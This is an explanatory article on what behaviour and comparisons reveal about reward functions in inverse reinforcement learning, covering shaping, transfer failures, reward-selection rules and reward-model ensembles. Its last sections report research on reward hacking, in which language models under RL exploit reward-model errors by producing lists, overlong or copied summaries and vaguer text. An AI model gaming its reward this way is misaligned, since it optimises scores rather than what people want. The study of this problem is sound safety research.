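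Behaviour also fails to reveal some changes other than potential shaping. When an action can lead to several next states, only its average reward affects what the agent should do. Suppose that when the warehouse robot drives fast, it delivers its parcel 90% of the time and collides with something the other 10%. With the earlier rewards of 1 and −5, the average is 0.4. A reward function that gives 0.4 in both cases has the same average, and so does one that gives −1 for a delivery and 13 for a collision. Skalse and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. It can also assign any reward to a step that cannot happen.

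With these two kinds of change, they work out what remains uncertain after unlimited data of several types:

| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot reveal | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Noisy-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes |
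| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behaviour | New rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with one potential for all starting states, and new rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | New rewards for impossible steps, multiplication by a positive number and, in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which ones are zero | Not always |

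### What demonstrations determine

Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but very little else. We can build another reward function with the same optimal behaviour by giving each state any value, then setting the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and the others fall short by any amount. For example, if we give both A and B a value of 0, the rewards could be 0 for moving in A, −5 for staying in A, 0 for staying in B and −0.1 for moving in B. An agent that maximises these rewards still goes to B and stays there.

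These rewards are not a shaped or rescaled version of the original ones. They work only because we know what the actions do in this environment. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change other than potential shaping and multiplying by a positive number may produce bad policies unless we assume more about the environment.

If someone always takes the shortest of three routes, their choice doesn't show which of the other two they would prefer if the shortest closed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimal behaviour does not determine the ranking of policies in any environment except those with one state and two actions. Recorded demonstrations reveal even less than the full policy because they cover only the states the agent visits. The rewards in other states could be almost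 anything that doesn't make those states worth visiting.

Many IRL methods assume *noisy rationality* instead, in which the agent usually but not always picks the better action. In the common Boltzmann model, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). The loss is the return the agent gives up by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. In the two-state example, staying in A for one extra step reduces the return from 9 to 8.1, a loss of 0.9. With β = 1, the agent therefore moves about 71% of the time.

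The shaped rewards imply the same 71%, because shaping changes the return of every action in a state by the same amount. Doubling all the rewards, however, doubles the loss and raises the figure to 86%. Noisy behaviour thus reveals the scale of the rewards, which optimal behaviour does not, but only if we know β, because doubling β would have the same effect on behaviour as doubling the rewards. Skalse and Abate show that noisy behaviour is also enough to rank all policies in the environment where the agent acted.

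Economists had already found much the same limit. They often model people as choosing the option with the highest sum of a stable reward and a random private shock. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, in this model, choices reveal the reward for each state and action only up to potential shaping. Kang shows that, with the standard shock distribution, the model predicts exactly the same behaviour as an IRL model in which the agent gets a bonus for varying its choices.

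Data from more than one environment can narrow the set. If we watched the noisy agent use both the old and the new controls, we would miss only changes to the rewards that leave its behaviour the same under both. In the two-state example, the only such change is adding the same number to all four rewards. Watching the agent use both sets of controls therefore tells us far more than any number of extra demonstrations with the old ones. Two types of data from a single environment can also complement each other if each distinguishes between rewards that the other can't.

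### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones

One might expect mistakes to make comparisons less informative, but in these results they do the opposite. Suppose people compare a single step of behaviour with an empty fragment in which nothing happens, whose return is zero. If they prefer the step with probability P, the Bradley-Terry model lets us solve for its reward:

R = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

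With β = 1, a step that people prefer 73% of the time has a reward of 1, and one that they prefer 95% of the time has a reward of 3. People who never made mistakes would prefer both steps every time, which would show only that both rewards are positive.

The sizes of the rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. If three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a coin toss between the worst and the best gives 1.5 on average, which is better than a certain reward of 1. If the best outcome has a reward of only 1.5, the coin toss gives 0.75 on average, and the certain reward is better. People who never make mistakes rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so noiseless comparisons may not be enough to find an optimal policy.

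In some environments, noiseless comparisons reveal the relative sizes of rewards, because people can compare trajectory fragments of different lengths. If they are indifferent between doing one task once and doing another task twice, that tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Other environments have no such ties.

The benefit of noise depends heavily on the assumption that people's mistakes follow a known curve. If people instead chose the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the gap in reward, the better one would win 90% of comparisons whether the gap was 1 or 3, and we would again learn only the order. Even a slightly different curve changes the estimated gaps. Preference rates of 73% and 99.9% imply that one gap is about seven times the other under the logistic curve, but only about five times if the noise has a bell-shaped distribution.

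Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both this dependence and their assumption of unlimited data. With β = 1, a reward of 7 implies about one mistake in 1,100 comparisons and a reward of 9 about one in 8,100, so telling them apart would take thousands of comparisons of the same pair. In practice, the extra information is therefore most reliable for options that are close in value.

Asking people to choose between gambles would reveal how much more they value one outcome than another, without any assumption about their mistakes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that consistent preferences between gambles fix the value of each outcome, except for the choice of zero point and unit. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to reward functions, showing that preferences between gambles over whole episodes determine the rewards of reachable steps up to a positive scale factor and potential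 shaping in which the potential has the same value at every starting state.

Comparisons of whole episodes cannot detect that kind of shaping, because it changes every episode's return by the same amount. Developers who compare only responses to the same prompt learn even less about the reward function, because adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards would not change any of those comparisons.

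### Using a learned reward in a new environment

Suppose the warehouse robot now works on a wet floor, where driving fast leads to a collision half the time. The true average reward for driving fast falls from 0.4 to −2, so the robot should wait, which has a reward of 0. But the reward function that assigns 0.4 to either outcome still gives driving fast an average of 0.4, and the one that assigns 13 to a collision now gives it an average of 6. A robot that maximises either function will drive fast, even though both perfectly fitted its behaviour on the dry floor.

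Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any true reward function and any change in the probabilities of the next states, we can find another reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly but gives whatever average reward we choose in the new environment, for every state and action whose probabilities changed. The proof uses two linear equations, one for the average of the possible next states' rewards weighted by the old probabilities, and one for the average weighted by the new probabilities. Because the two sets of probabilities differ, we can always choose rewards that produce any pair of averages, including one that keeps the old average fixed.

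The theorem applies to every data source that cannot detect S′-redistribution, including optimal and noisy-rational behaviour. Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal more about the reward, because people can compare a delivery with a collision directly. But they still don't determine the rewards for impossible steps, and a change in the environment may make those steps possible. In the two-state example, "move" could never keep the agent in A until someone rewired the controls.

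Skalse and Abate strengthen the result with a measure of distance between reward functions that ignores differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. A small distance guarantees that maximising one reward function loses little reward as measured by the other. For behavioural data, the worst-case distance reaches its maximum of 1 after any change in the environment's probabilities, however slight. It also reaches 1 after any change in the discount, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

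This worst case may be too pessimistic for small changes in the environment. If the collision rate rises only from 10% to 11%, a misleading average reward of 100 for driving fast requires a gap of almost 10,000 between the rewards for a collision and a delivery. The theorem allows rewards of any size, but a developer who limits their size also limits how far a small change can shift the average. In practice, the risk therefore depends partly on how the learning method chooses among the rewards that fit.

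The theorem also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If each state and action has only one reward, redistribution disappears and the proof no longer works. Transfer is still unsafe under that restriction, because potential shaping remains, and the failure after the rewiring involved only rewards of this kind. The restriction is also a substantive assumption about what people want. Someone who cares about collisions cares about what happens after the robot drives fast, so a fixed reward of 0.4 for driving fast is right only while the collision rate is 10%.

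### Continuous states and actions

Most of these proofs assume a finite list of states and actions, whereas a robot arm can move to any angle within a range. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for noisy-rational behaviour to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and an agent that gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The agent's behaviour still determines the reward for each state and action only up to potential shaping, as in the finite case, and arbitrary changes in cases that have zero probability of occurring.

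*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes a way to extract a score for each action from a *diffusion policy*, which generates a robot's actions by gradually refining random noise. The scores rank the actions within each state correctly, but they include an unknown offset for each state, so they can't be used to compare states. Using them as rewards preserves the optimal policy if the offsets have the form of potential shaping, but may change it otherwise. In the two-state example, if we subtract 5 from both of B's shaped rewards, the right action still ranks first in each state, but an agent that maximises the resulting rewards never leaves A.

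More demonstrations improve only the part of the reward estimate that behaviour can reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error excludes any change in the weights that would leave behaviour the same. Weights that differ only by such a change remain exactly tied, so the learning method has to choose between them on some other basis.

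## How do inverse reward learning methods pick one reward?

An agent that walks from place A to place B may like B, or it may dislike A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to show why behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. They find no general agreement on how to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Each method has its own rule, which is right only if some assumption about the agent or its reward is true.

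### The largest gap over the alternatives

Ng and Russell's main rule in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* chooses the reward under which departing from the demonstrated behaviour would lose the most return. The rule adds up, over all states, the gap between the return from the demonstrated action and the return from taking another action once. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two additions. A cap on the size of each reward stops the gaps from growing without limit, and a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards favours rewards that are zero in most states.

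In the two-state example, suppose the reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. The demonstrator goes to B and stays there. In either state, its action is worth 0.9 × (R_B − R_A) more than the alternative, so the objective is

1.8(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|).

When λ is below 1.8, the best solution gives B a reward of 1 and A a reward of −1, so the agent appears to like B and dislike A as strongly as the limit allows. Above 1.8, the best solution is a reward of zero everywhere. The rule assumes that the demonstrator cares a great deal about its choices, so it would attribute a strong preference to someone who only slightly prefers tea to coffee.

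Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that is known to be bad. Among the rewards that fit, they choose one that maximises the demonstrators' average return minus the baseline's return. For a language model, the baseline can be the model before fine-tuning. Maximising this difference excludes any reward under which the demonstrators do no better than the baseline, though several rewards may still tie for the largest difference.

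They also require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. In the two-state example with a random baseline, the rule gives the entire reward to choosing "stay" in B, because that is where the demonstrator differs most from random behaviour. The true reward is for being in B, whatever the agent does there. If someone swapped the controls in B, an agent maximising the learned reward would keep choosing "stay" and spend half its time in A.

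### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL in 2008. It describes behaviour by features, such as the time a driver spends on motorways. Many policies can match the demonstrator's average feature totals, and the method selects the most random one. This is equivalent to fitting a noisy-rational model, whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, by adjusting the weights until the model's average totals match the demonstrator's.

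Entropy therefore determines the choice between policies, while the choice of reward depends on the features. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of the documentation for the software package econirl, treats the result as a reward only within the features the user supplied. With a single feature for being in B, fitting the agent that makes the better choice 71% of the time recovers the correct weight of 1. With a separate feature for each of the four combinations of state and action, every shaped version of the reward fits equally well.

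In that case the optimiser determines which reward is chosen. Each gradient step is proportional to the difference between how often the demonstrator and the current model take each action in each state. Potential shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it is perpendicular to all such differences. Gradient ascent from zero therefore never moves in a shaping direction. Among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, it ends at the one with the smallest sum of squares, even if, as with the two weights, the objective doesn't include that criterion.

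### Imitation that leaves no reward behind

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon based generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) on inverse reinforcement learning with a convex penalty on the reward. They proved that learning a penalised reward and then maximising it is equivalent to directly matching how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The penalty determines how much each kind of mismatch counts. They chose a penalty that lets a classifier estimate the mismatch by learning to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's.

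According to econirl, the best classifier's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the demonstrator's and the imitator's visit rates. If the imitation succeeds, the rates are equal and the score is zero for everything the demonstrator does. This is the zero reward that Ng and Russell wanted to exclude. It is harmless for copying the demonstrator, but it gives an agent nothing to maximise when the controls change.

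A later method, IQ-Learn, learns the value of each action and calculates a reward from those values. Adding a constant to all the values in one state changes the reward but not the fit to the demonstrations, so only the regularizer determines which reward IQ-Learn picks.

### Restrictions on the form of the reward

Another approach is to allow only rewards that depend on the state. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) also trains a classifier, but it divides the score into a reward g for the current state and a potential h:

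g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term h is meant to absorb all the potential shaping and leave the true reward in g. Kang shows that this works, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has only one possible outcome, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. Random outcomes bring it back because the score contains the potential of the state that actually followed, whereas the agent chose its action according to the average over possible next states.

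In the two-state example, a potential of φ on B and 0 on A makes the reward for moving from A to B 0.9φ and leaves the reward for staying in A at 0. These must be equal if the reward depends only on the state, so φ must be 0, which gives the true reward. If moving actually cost 0.5, equal rewards in A would require φ ≈ 0.56, but equal rewards in B would require φ ≈ −0.56, so no state-only reward could explain the agent's noisy behaviour.

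Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state instead, often at zero. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, this anchor action is replacing the engine. Given the anchor, the agent's behaviour, the discount and the probabilities of the next states, only one reward is possible. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences.

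The choice of anchor action still matters if the reward will be used in a new environment. Setting the reward for "stay" to zero in both states of the example requires φ = 10, which produces the shaped reward of 9 for moving in A and traps the agent there after someone rewires A's controls. Setting the reward for "move" to zero gives a reward that works after the rewiring. Both rewards fit the original behaviour equally well, so the anchor needs to be an action whose reward is known from some other source.

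### Small rewards and simple rewards

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward with the smallest average square. Exactly one of the shaped rewards has this property, and small errors in the estimated policy cause only small errors in that reward. They present it as a standard representative of the rewards that fit, without claiming that it is the true one.

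Sparsity is a different kind of simplicity, in which the best reward has the fewest non-zero entries. The table compares these rules and the previous two in the two-state example. The potential on A is fixed at 0, and least squares gives all four rewards equal weight.

| Potential on B | Move in A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Move in B | Rules that choose it | Does an agent starting in A reach B after A is rewired? |
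|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | State-only; sparsity (tied) | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.40 | Least squares | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | Sparsity (tied) | No |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | Sparsity (tied); anchor on "stay" | No |

Three rewards tie for sparsest, and only one of them still works after the rewiring. Minimising the number of non-zero entries is hard in large problems, so developers often minimise the sum of absolute values instead. That breaks the tie in favour of φ = 1, which fails after the rewiring.

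Least squares succeeds here because its potential is below about 0.91, the point at which staying in A becomes more attractive than going to B. This is partly luck, because if someone also swapped the controls in B, the least-squares reward would lead the agent to leave B and stay in A.

Even fixing the potential on A can matter. Belomestny and colleagues weight the reward for each state and action by how often the demonstrator takes that action in that state. If the demonstrator makes the better choice 90% of the time and A is fixed at 0, their weights would give φ = 1, which fails. Their definition leaves both potentials free, which makes the difference between them 0.55, and that does not fail. Adding the same number to both potentials shifts all the rewards equally, so it never affects behaviour, but it does affect which reward is smallest.

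A Bayesian method, such as the one that Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, assigns every reward a probability, and the prior determines the relative probabilities of rewards that predict the same behaviour. Suppose each of the four rewards has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the method observes unlimited noisy behaviour, and with the potential on A still fixed, φ has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.74. The most probable reward is the least-squares one, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that different behaviour is optimal under the true reward after the rewiring. A developer who keeps only the most probable reward can't see this risk.

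Shehab and colleagues use simplicity to choose among rewards that change over time, as when an animal explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. One of their rules selects the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. To find it, their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour. Another rule selects rewards built from as few features as possible.

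In tests on simulated agents whose rewards changed five times in 50 steps, the first rule found all the changes from the exact policy or from 8 million demonstrations, but only 1.1 on average from 200,000. With less data, more explanations fit, and the rule chooses the simplest. Rewards learned with the second rule transferred better to altered grids than those from maximum entropy IRL. However, the true rewards in that test combined just two features, so the rule's assumption was correct by design.

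### Keeping the whole set and shrinking it

A method can also return every reward that fits. This *feasible reward set* is easy to describe for a known environment with finitely many states and actions, because the condition that no other policy has a higher return becomes a list of linear inequalities. A developer can then check whether every reward in the set leads to the same decision. But training an agent usually requires choosing one reward. In separate work, Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the centre of the set, which is another selection rule.

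More informative data can make the choice of reward matter less. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing a noisy-rational agent in several environments can narrow the set of feasible rewards, as the old and new controls did in the two-state example. Each environment has its own feasible set, and if the agent wants the same things in each environment, the true reward must lie in all of these sets.

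Optimal behaviour is less informative, so identifying the reward from it takes more environments. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's 2016 analysis relies on a class of environments that contains every possible set of next-state probabilities. Even then, the reward's scale and any constant added to it remain unknown.

Several demonstrators can also narrow the set of possible rewards, even if none of them is very good. Kim and colleagues ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible, then keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the demonstrator visits new state-action pairs often enough and its permitted shortfall is small enough. For example, suppose the earlier demonstrators covered 10 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time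 on other pairs, counting later steps for less. On Kim and colleagues' scale, where all the rewards add up to 1, any permitted shortfall below 0.02 is then small enough.

They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured error as how far a perfect demonstrator would fall short under the learned reward. With their method, the error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats frequent actions as desirable and most demonstrators routinely missed most shortcuts.

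A similar test trained a small language model on demonstrators that could each use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores were higher for a correct answer than for a slightly faulty one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

The limits on the shortfall are the weak point, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and behaviour alone does not show how badly someone is doing. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune. They start with loose limits and tighten them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

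### Errors in the model of behaviour

Every method so far assumes some relationship between what an agent wants and what it does. Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Under this model, someone who stays up scrolling every night and regrets it every morning would seem to prefer scrolling to sleep.

Skalse and Abate study how far behaviour can depart from an assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. This depends on which part of the model is mistaken. In the Boltzmann model, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, but a wrong discount factor can be much worse.

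Suppose a person values one cake at 1 and two cakes at 2, and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day. Two cakes in ten days are worth 0.70 today, so the person usually takes one cake now. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 would infer from the same choices that the person values two cakes at only 0.77. It would conclude that the person prefers one cake to two, and would give them one even when two were available immediately. With a delay of 63 days and unlimited data, assuming 0.91 instead of 0.90 is enough to cause the same reversal.

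Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more realistic models reduced them. Other researchers have modelled people who are averse to risk or who overvalue immediate rewards. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data before inferring the reward, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will be free of error, so they want to know how much error a method can tolerate.

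### What an agent wants and how well it plans

Learning the reward and the behavioural model together creates a deeper ambiguity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Any reward can explain any behaviour given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Without further assumptions, an AI system that tries to help the person therefore has no safe policy, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

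The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that it does not help. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward gives the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of these pairs:

- a planner that always behaves this way, with a reward of zero;
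- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

All of them are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. The same reasoning applies if we reverse a sensible explanation by changing the sign of the reward and having the planner change it back before planning. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

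In the two-state example, the agent may go to B because it likes B and plans well, or because it hates B and reliably chooses the worst available action. Both explanations predict that it will go to B before and after the rewiring, so observing it in more environments cannot distinguish them. A helper that believed the second explanation would try to keep the agent out of B.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which behaviours are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to include such details for every bias.

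This part of the argument is less secure than the result about reversed rewards. Any program that reproduces people's behaviour must also reproduce their biases, so it must already be complex. If people's actions come from something like wants and planning, the reasonable pair might be the shortest program, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from it. But the reasonable pair might be only a few symbols shorter than the reversed pair, and the difference would depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence, which is the same problem Goodman raised with "grue". It would be unwise to risk someone's welfare on so small a difference.

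Another objection is that the argument would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and a degenerate theory could have empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists can set up new initial conditions and check what follows, so a bad division between laws and conditions leads to failed predictions. New experiments can't rule out the reversed explanation of a person this way, because it still predicts every choice correctly.

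A more practical reply is that people tell us what they want and which of their actions they regret. But speech is behaviour too, and an agent that always acts against its own interests would also misreport them. To use what people say as evidence, we have to assume that they are usually sincere and know something about what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a good reward or a reasonable planner and cannot come from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Even the weak assumption that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed explanation, which describes someone who does worse than chance. This assumption does not rule out the explanation that a person wants to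 do whatever they do, so a learner would need further assumptions to recognise any mistake.

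## Why do reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree, and does combining them help?

Developers of language models learn rewards mainly from comparisons, not demonstrations. To build a reward model, they take a language model pretrained to predict large amounts of text, replace its last layer with one that outputs a score, and fine-tune it on the comparisons. Repeating this with the same comparisons produces reward models that are equally accurate but often give different responses the highest score. The obvious remedy is to combine the models into an *ensemble*, which reduces the effect of any one model's mistake. How much this helps depends on why the models disagree.

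### A free constant for every prompt

Part of the disagreement comes from an exact tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer response y₂ to response y₁, given the prompt x, is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Suppose we add a number C(x) to every score for this prompt. The difference becomes (r(x, y₂) + C(x)) − (r(x, y₁) + C(x)), and C(x) cancels. Every comparison is exactly as likely as before, even if we add a different constant for each prompt. The data therefore say nothing about these constants, and each training run ends up with whichever ones its seed and starting weights produce.

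This is harmless when a single model picks the best response to a prompt but can matter when we combine models. Suppose model 1 scores two responses 3 and 1, and model 2 scores them −5 and −4. A cautious developer might judge each response by its lowest score, and a less cautious one by its mean score.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | Response 1 |
| Model 2 | −5 | −4 | Response 2 |
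| Minimum | −5 | −4 | Response 2 |
| Mean | −1 | −1.5 | Response 1 |
| Model 2 with 10 added | 5 | 6 | Response 2 |
| Minimum after the change | 3 | 1 | Response 1 |
| Mean after the change | 4 | 3.5 | Response 1 |

Adding 10 to all of model 2's scores can't be detected from comparisons, but it reverses the choice made by the minimum. Model 2 originally scores both responses lower than model 1 does, so the minimum equals model 2's score. After the change, it equals model 1's. The mean rises by 5 for both responses, so its choice stays the same. Rules that penalise disagreement have the same weakness as the minimum, because the constants affect how far apart the models' scores are. The median also has this weakness if there are at least three models.

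Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, settle the constants with an extra term in training. For each pair, with y⁺ the response people preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected, the reward model maximises

log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

They set η to 0.01. (Their formula adds the penalty, but it should be subtracted because training maximises the objective.) The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores and the penalty only on their sum, so the penalty can pull the sum to zero without changing the difference. In the example, model 1's scores become 1 and −1, and model 2's become −0.5 and 0.5. Response 1 now has the higher minimum score, whatever constants the models had before. If a prompt appears in several pairs, the sums usually can't all be zero, and the penalty then changes the differences slightly.

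This centring penalty is a regularizer that makes scores comparable between models but not between prompts. A score of zero means "as good as the average of the two responses in the training pair", whether both were excellent or terrible.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Centred models can still disagree about which response is better, because the comparisons cover only a small part of what a language model might write. To measure this form of underspecification, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, again changing only the seed.

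In two of the tasks, the reward models learned from human comparisons: one task compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the other compared a chat assistant's replies. Eisenstein and colleagues tested them on new responses with *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16.

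| Task and model size (parameters) | Accuracy on held-out comparisons, with standard deviation | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Chat replies, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
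| Chat replies, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Chat replies, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

The models' accuracies typically differ by less than a percentage point, but two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Random picks would match about 6% of the time, so the models still agree much more often than chance. Larger models were more accurate but did not agree more often.

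The scores suggest that the best few responses differ in quality, so different picks can do harm. When one of the largest reward models for summaries picked the best of 64, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than an average summary. Reward models with the same pretraining seed put the improvement at 1.96 points, and those with different pretraining seeds put it at 1.68. Choosing the highest score favours summaries that the model overrates, so some of the apparent improvement is error, and models with the same pretraining share part of that error.

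Reinforcement learning makes the disagreement worse. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each post from the language model in training and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially between reward models with different pretraining seeds and when only a weak penalty kept the language model close to its starting point. Training had moved the summaries away from the kind that people had compared, so the comparisons constrained the scores less.

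### Turning five scores into one

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and combined the scores in four ways. The table gives results for the largest models when the combined score was used to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 chat replies. A win means a separate, larger reward model scored the pick above a response the language model gave without best-of-n.

| Rule | Summaries, five fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, five pretraining seeds | Chat, five fine-tuning seeds | Chat, five pretraining seeds |
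|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble did better than a single reward model, which won 85.3% of the time on summaries and 77.9% on chat. Under every rule, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those with different fine-tuning seeds. This difference in seeds mattered more than the choice of rule for summaries, but less for chat. The plain mean did best in every column. More cautious rules did slightly better only in some of the tests with smaller summary models. With the smallest models, for example, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate of the ensemble with different pretraining seeds from 72.1% to 73.1%. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with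 Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) also reports that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation performed about as well as the plain mean.

Ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning, where a language model can learn to earn high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, which is called *reward hacking*. With the 770-million-parameter summary models, Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting model from 0.03 to 0.01, which allowed harder optimisation. As scored by the larger reward model, summary quality fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with the mean of five fine-tuning seeds, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the mean of five pretraining seeds. But with the smallest models, the same change made the summaries worse for the single reward model and both ensembles.

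The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors it was meant to detect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, to judge which responses were better. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores had.

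Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, and so does running five reward models on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights instead of their scores, so only one network has to be run. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs badly. According to *WARM*, it works here because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are *linearly mode connected*, which means roughly that networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well. The method therefore can't be used with separately pretrained models, the more diverse kind of ensemble that did best in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

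Other low-compute ensembles share one network and give each member only its own final layer or its own small set of extra weights (LoRA). *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews work in which the LoRA version was more effective against reward hacking. The members of these ensembles share their pretraining too.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Some failures remained even with five pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which reinforcement learning had changed the language model's outputs far beyond anything in the comparisons, and found five:

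- Chat replies turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half after training with the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied passages from the post that were twice as long.
- In the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
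- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

Training against the individual reward models produced much the same changes. Because all the members scored these changes as improvements, no way of combining their scores could have prevented them.

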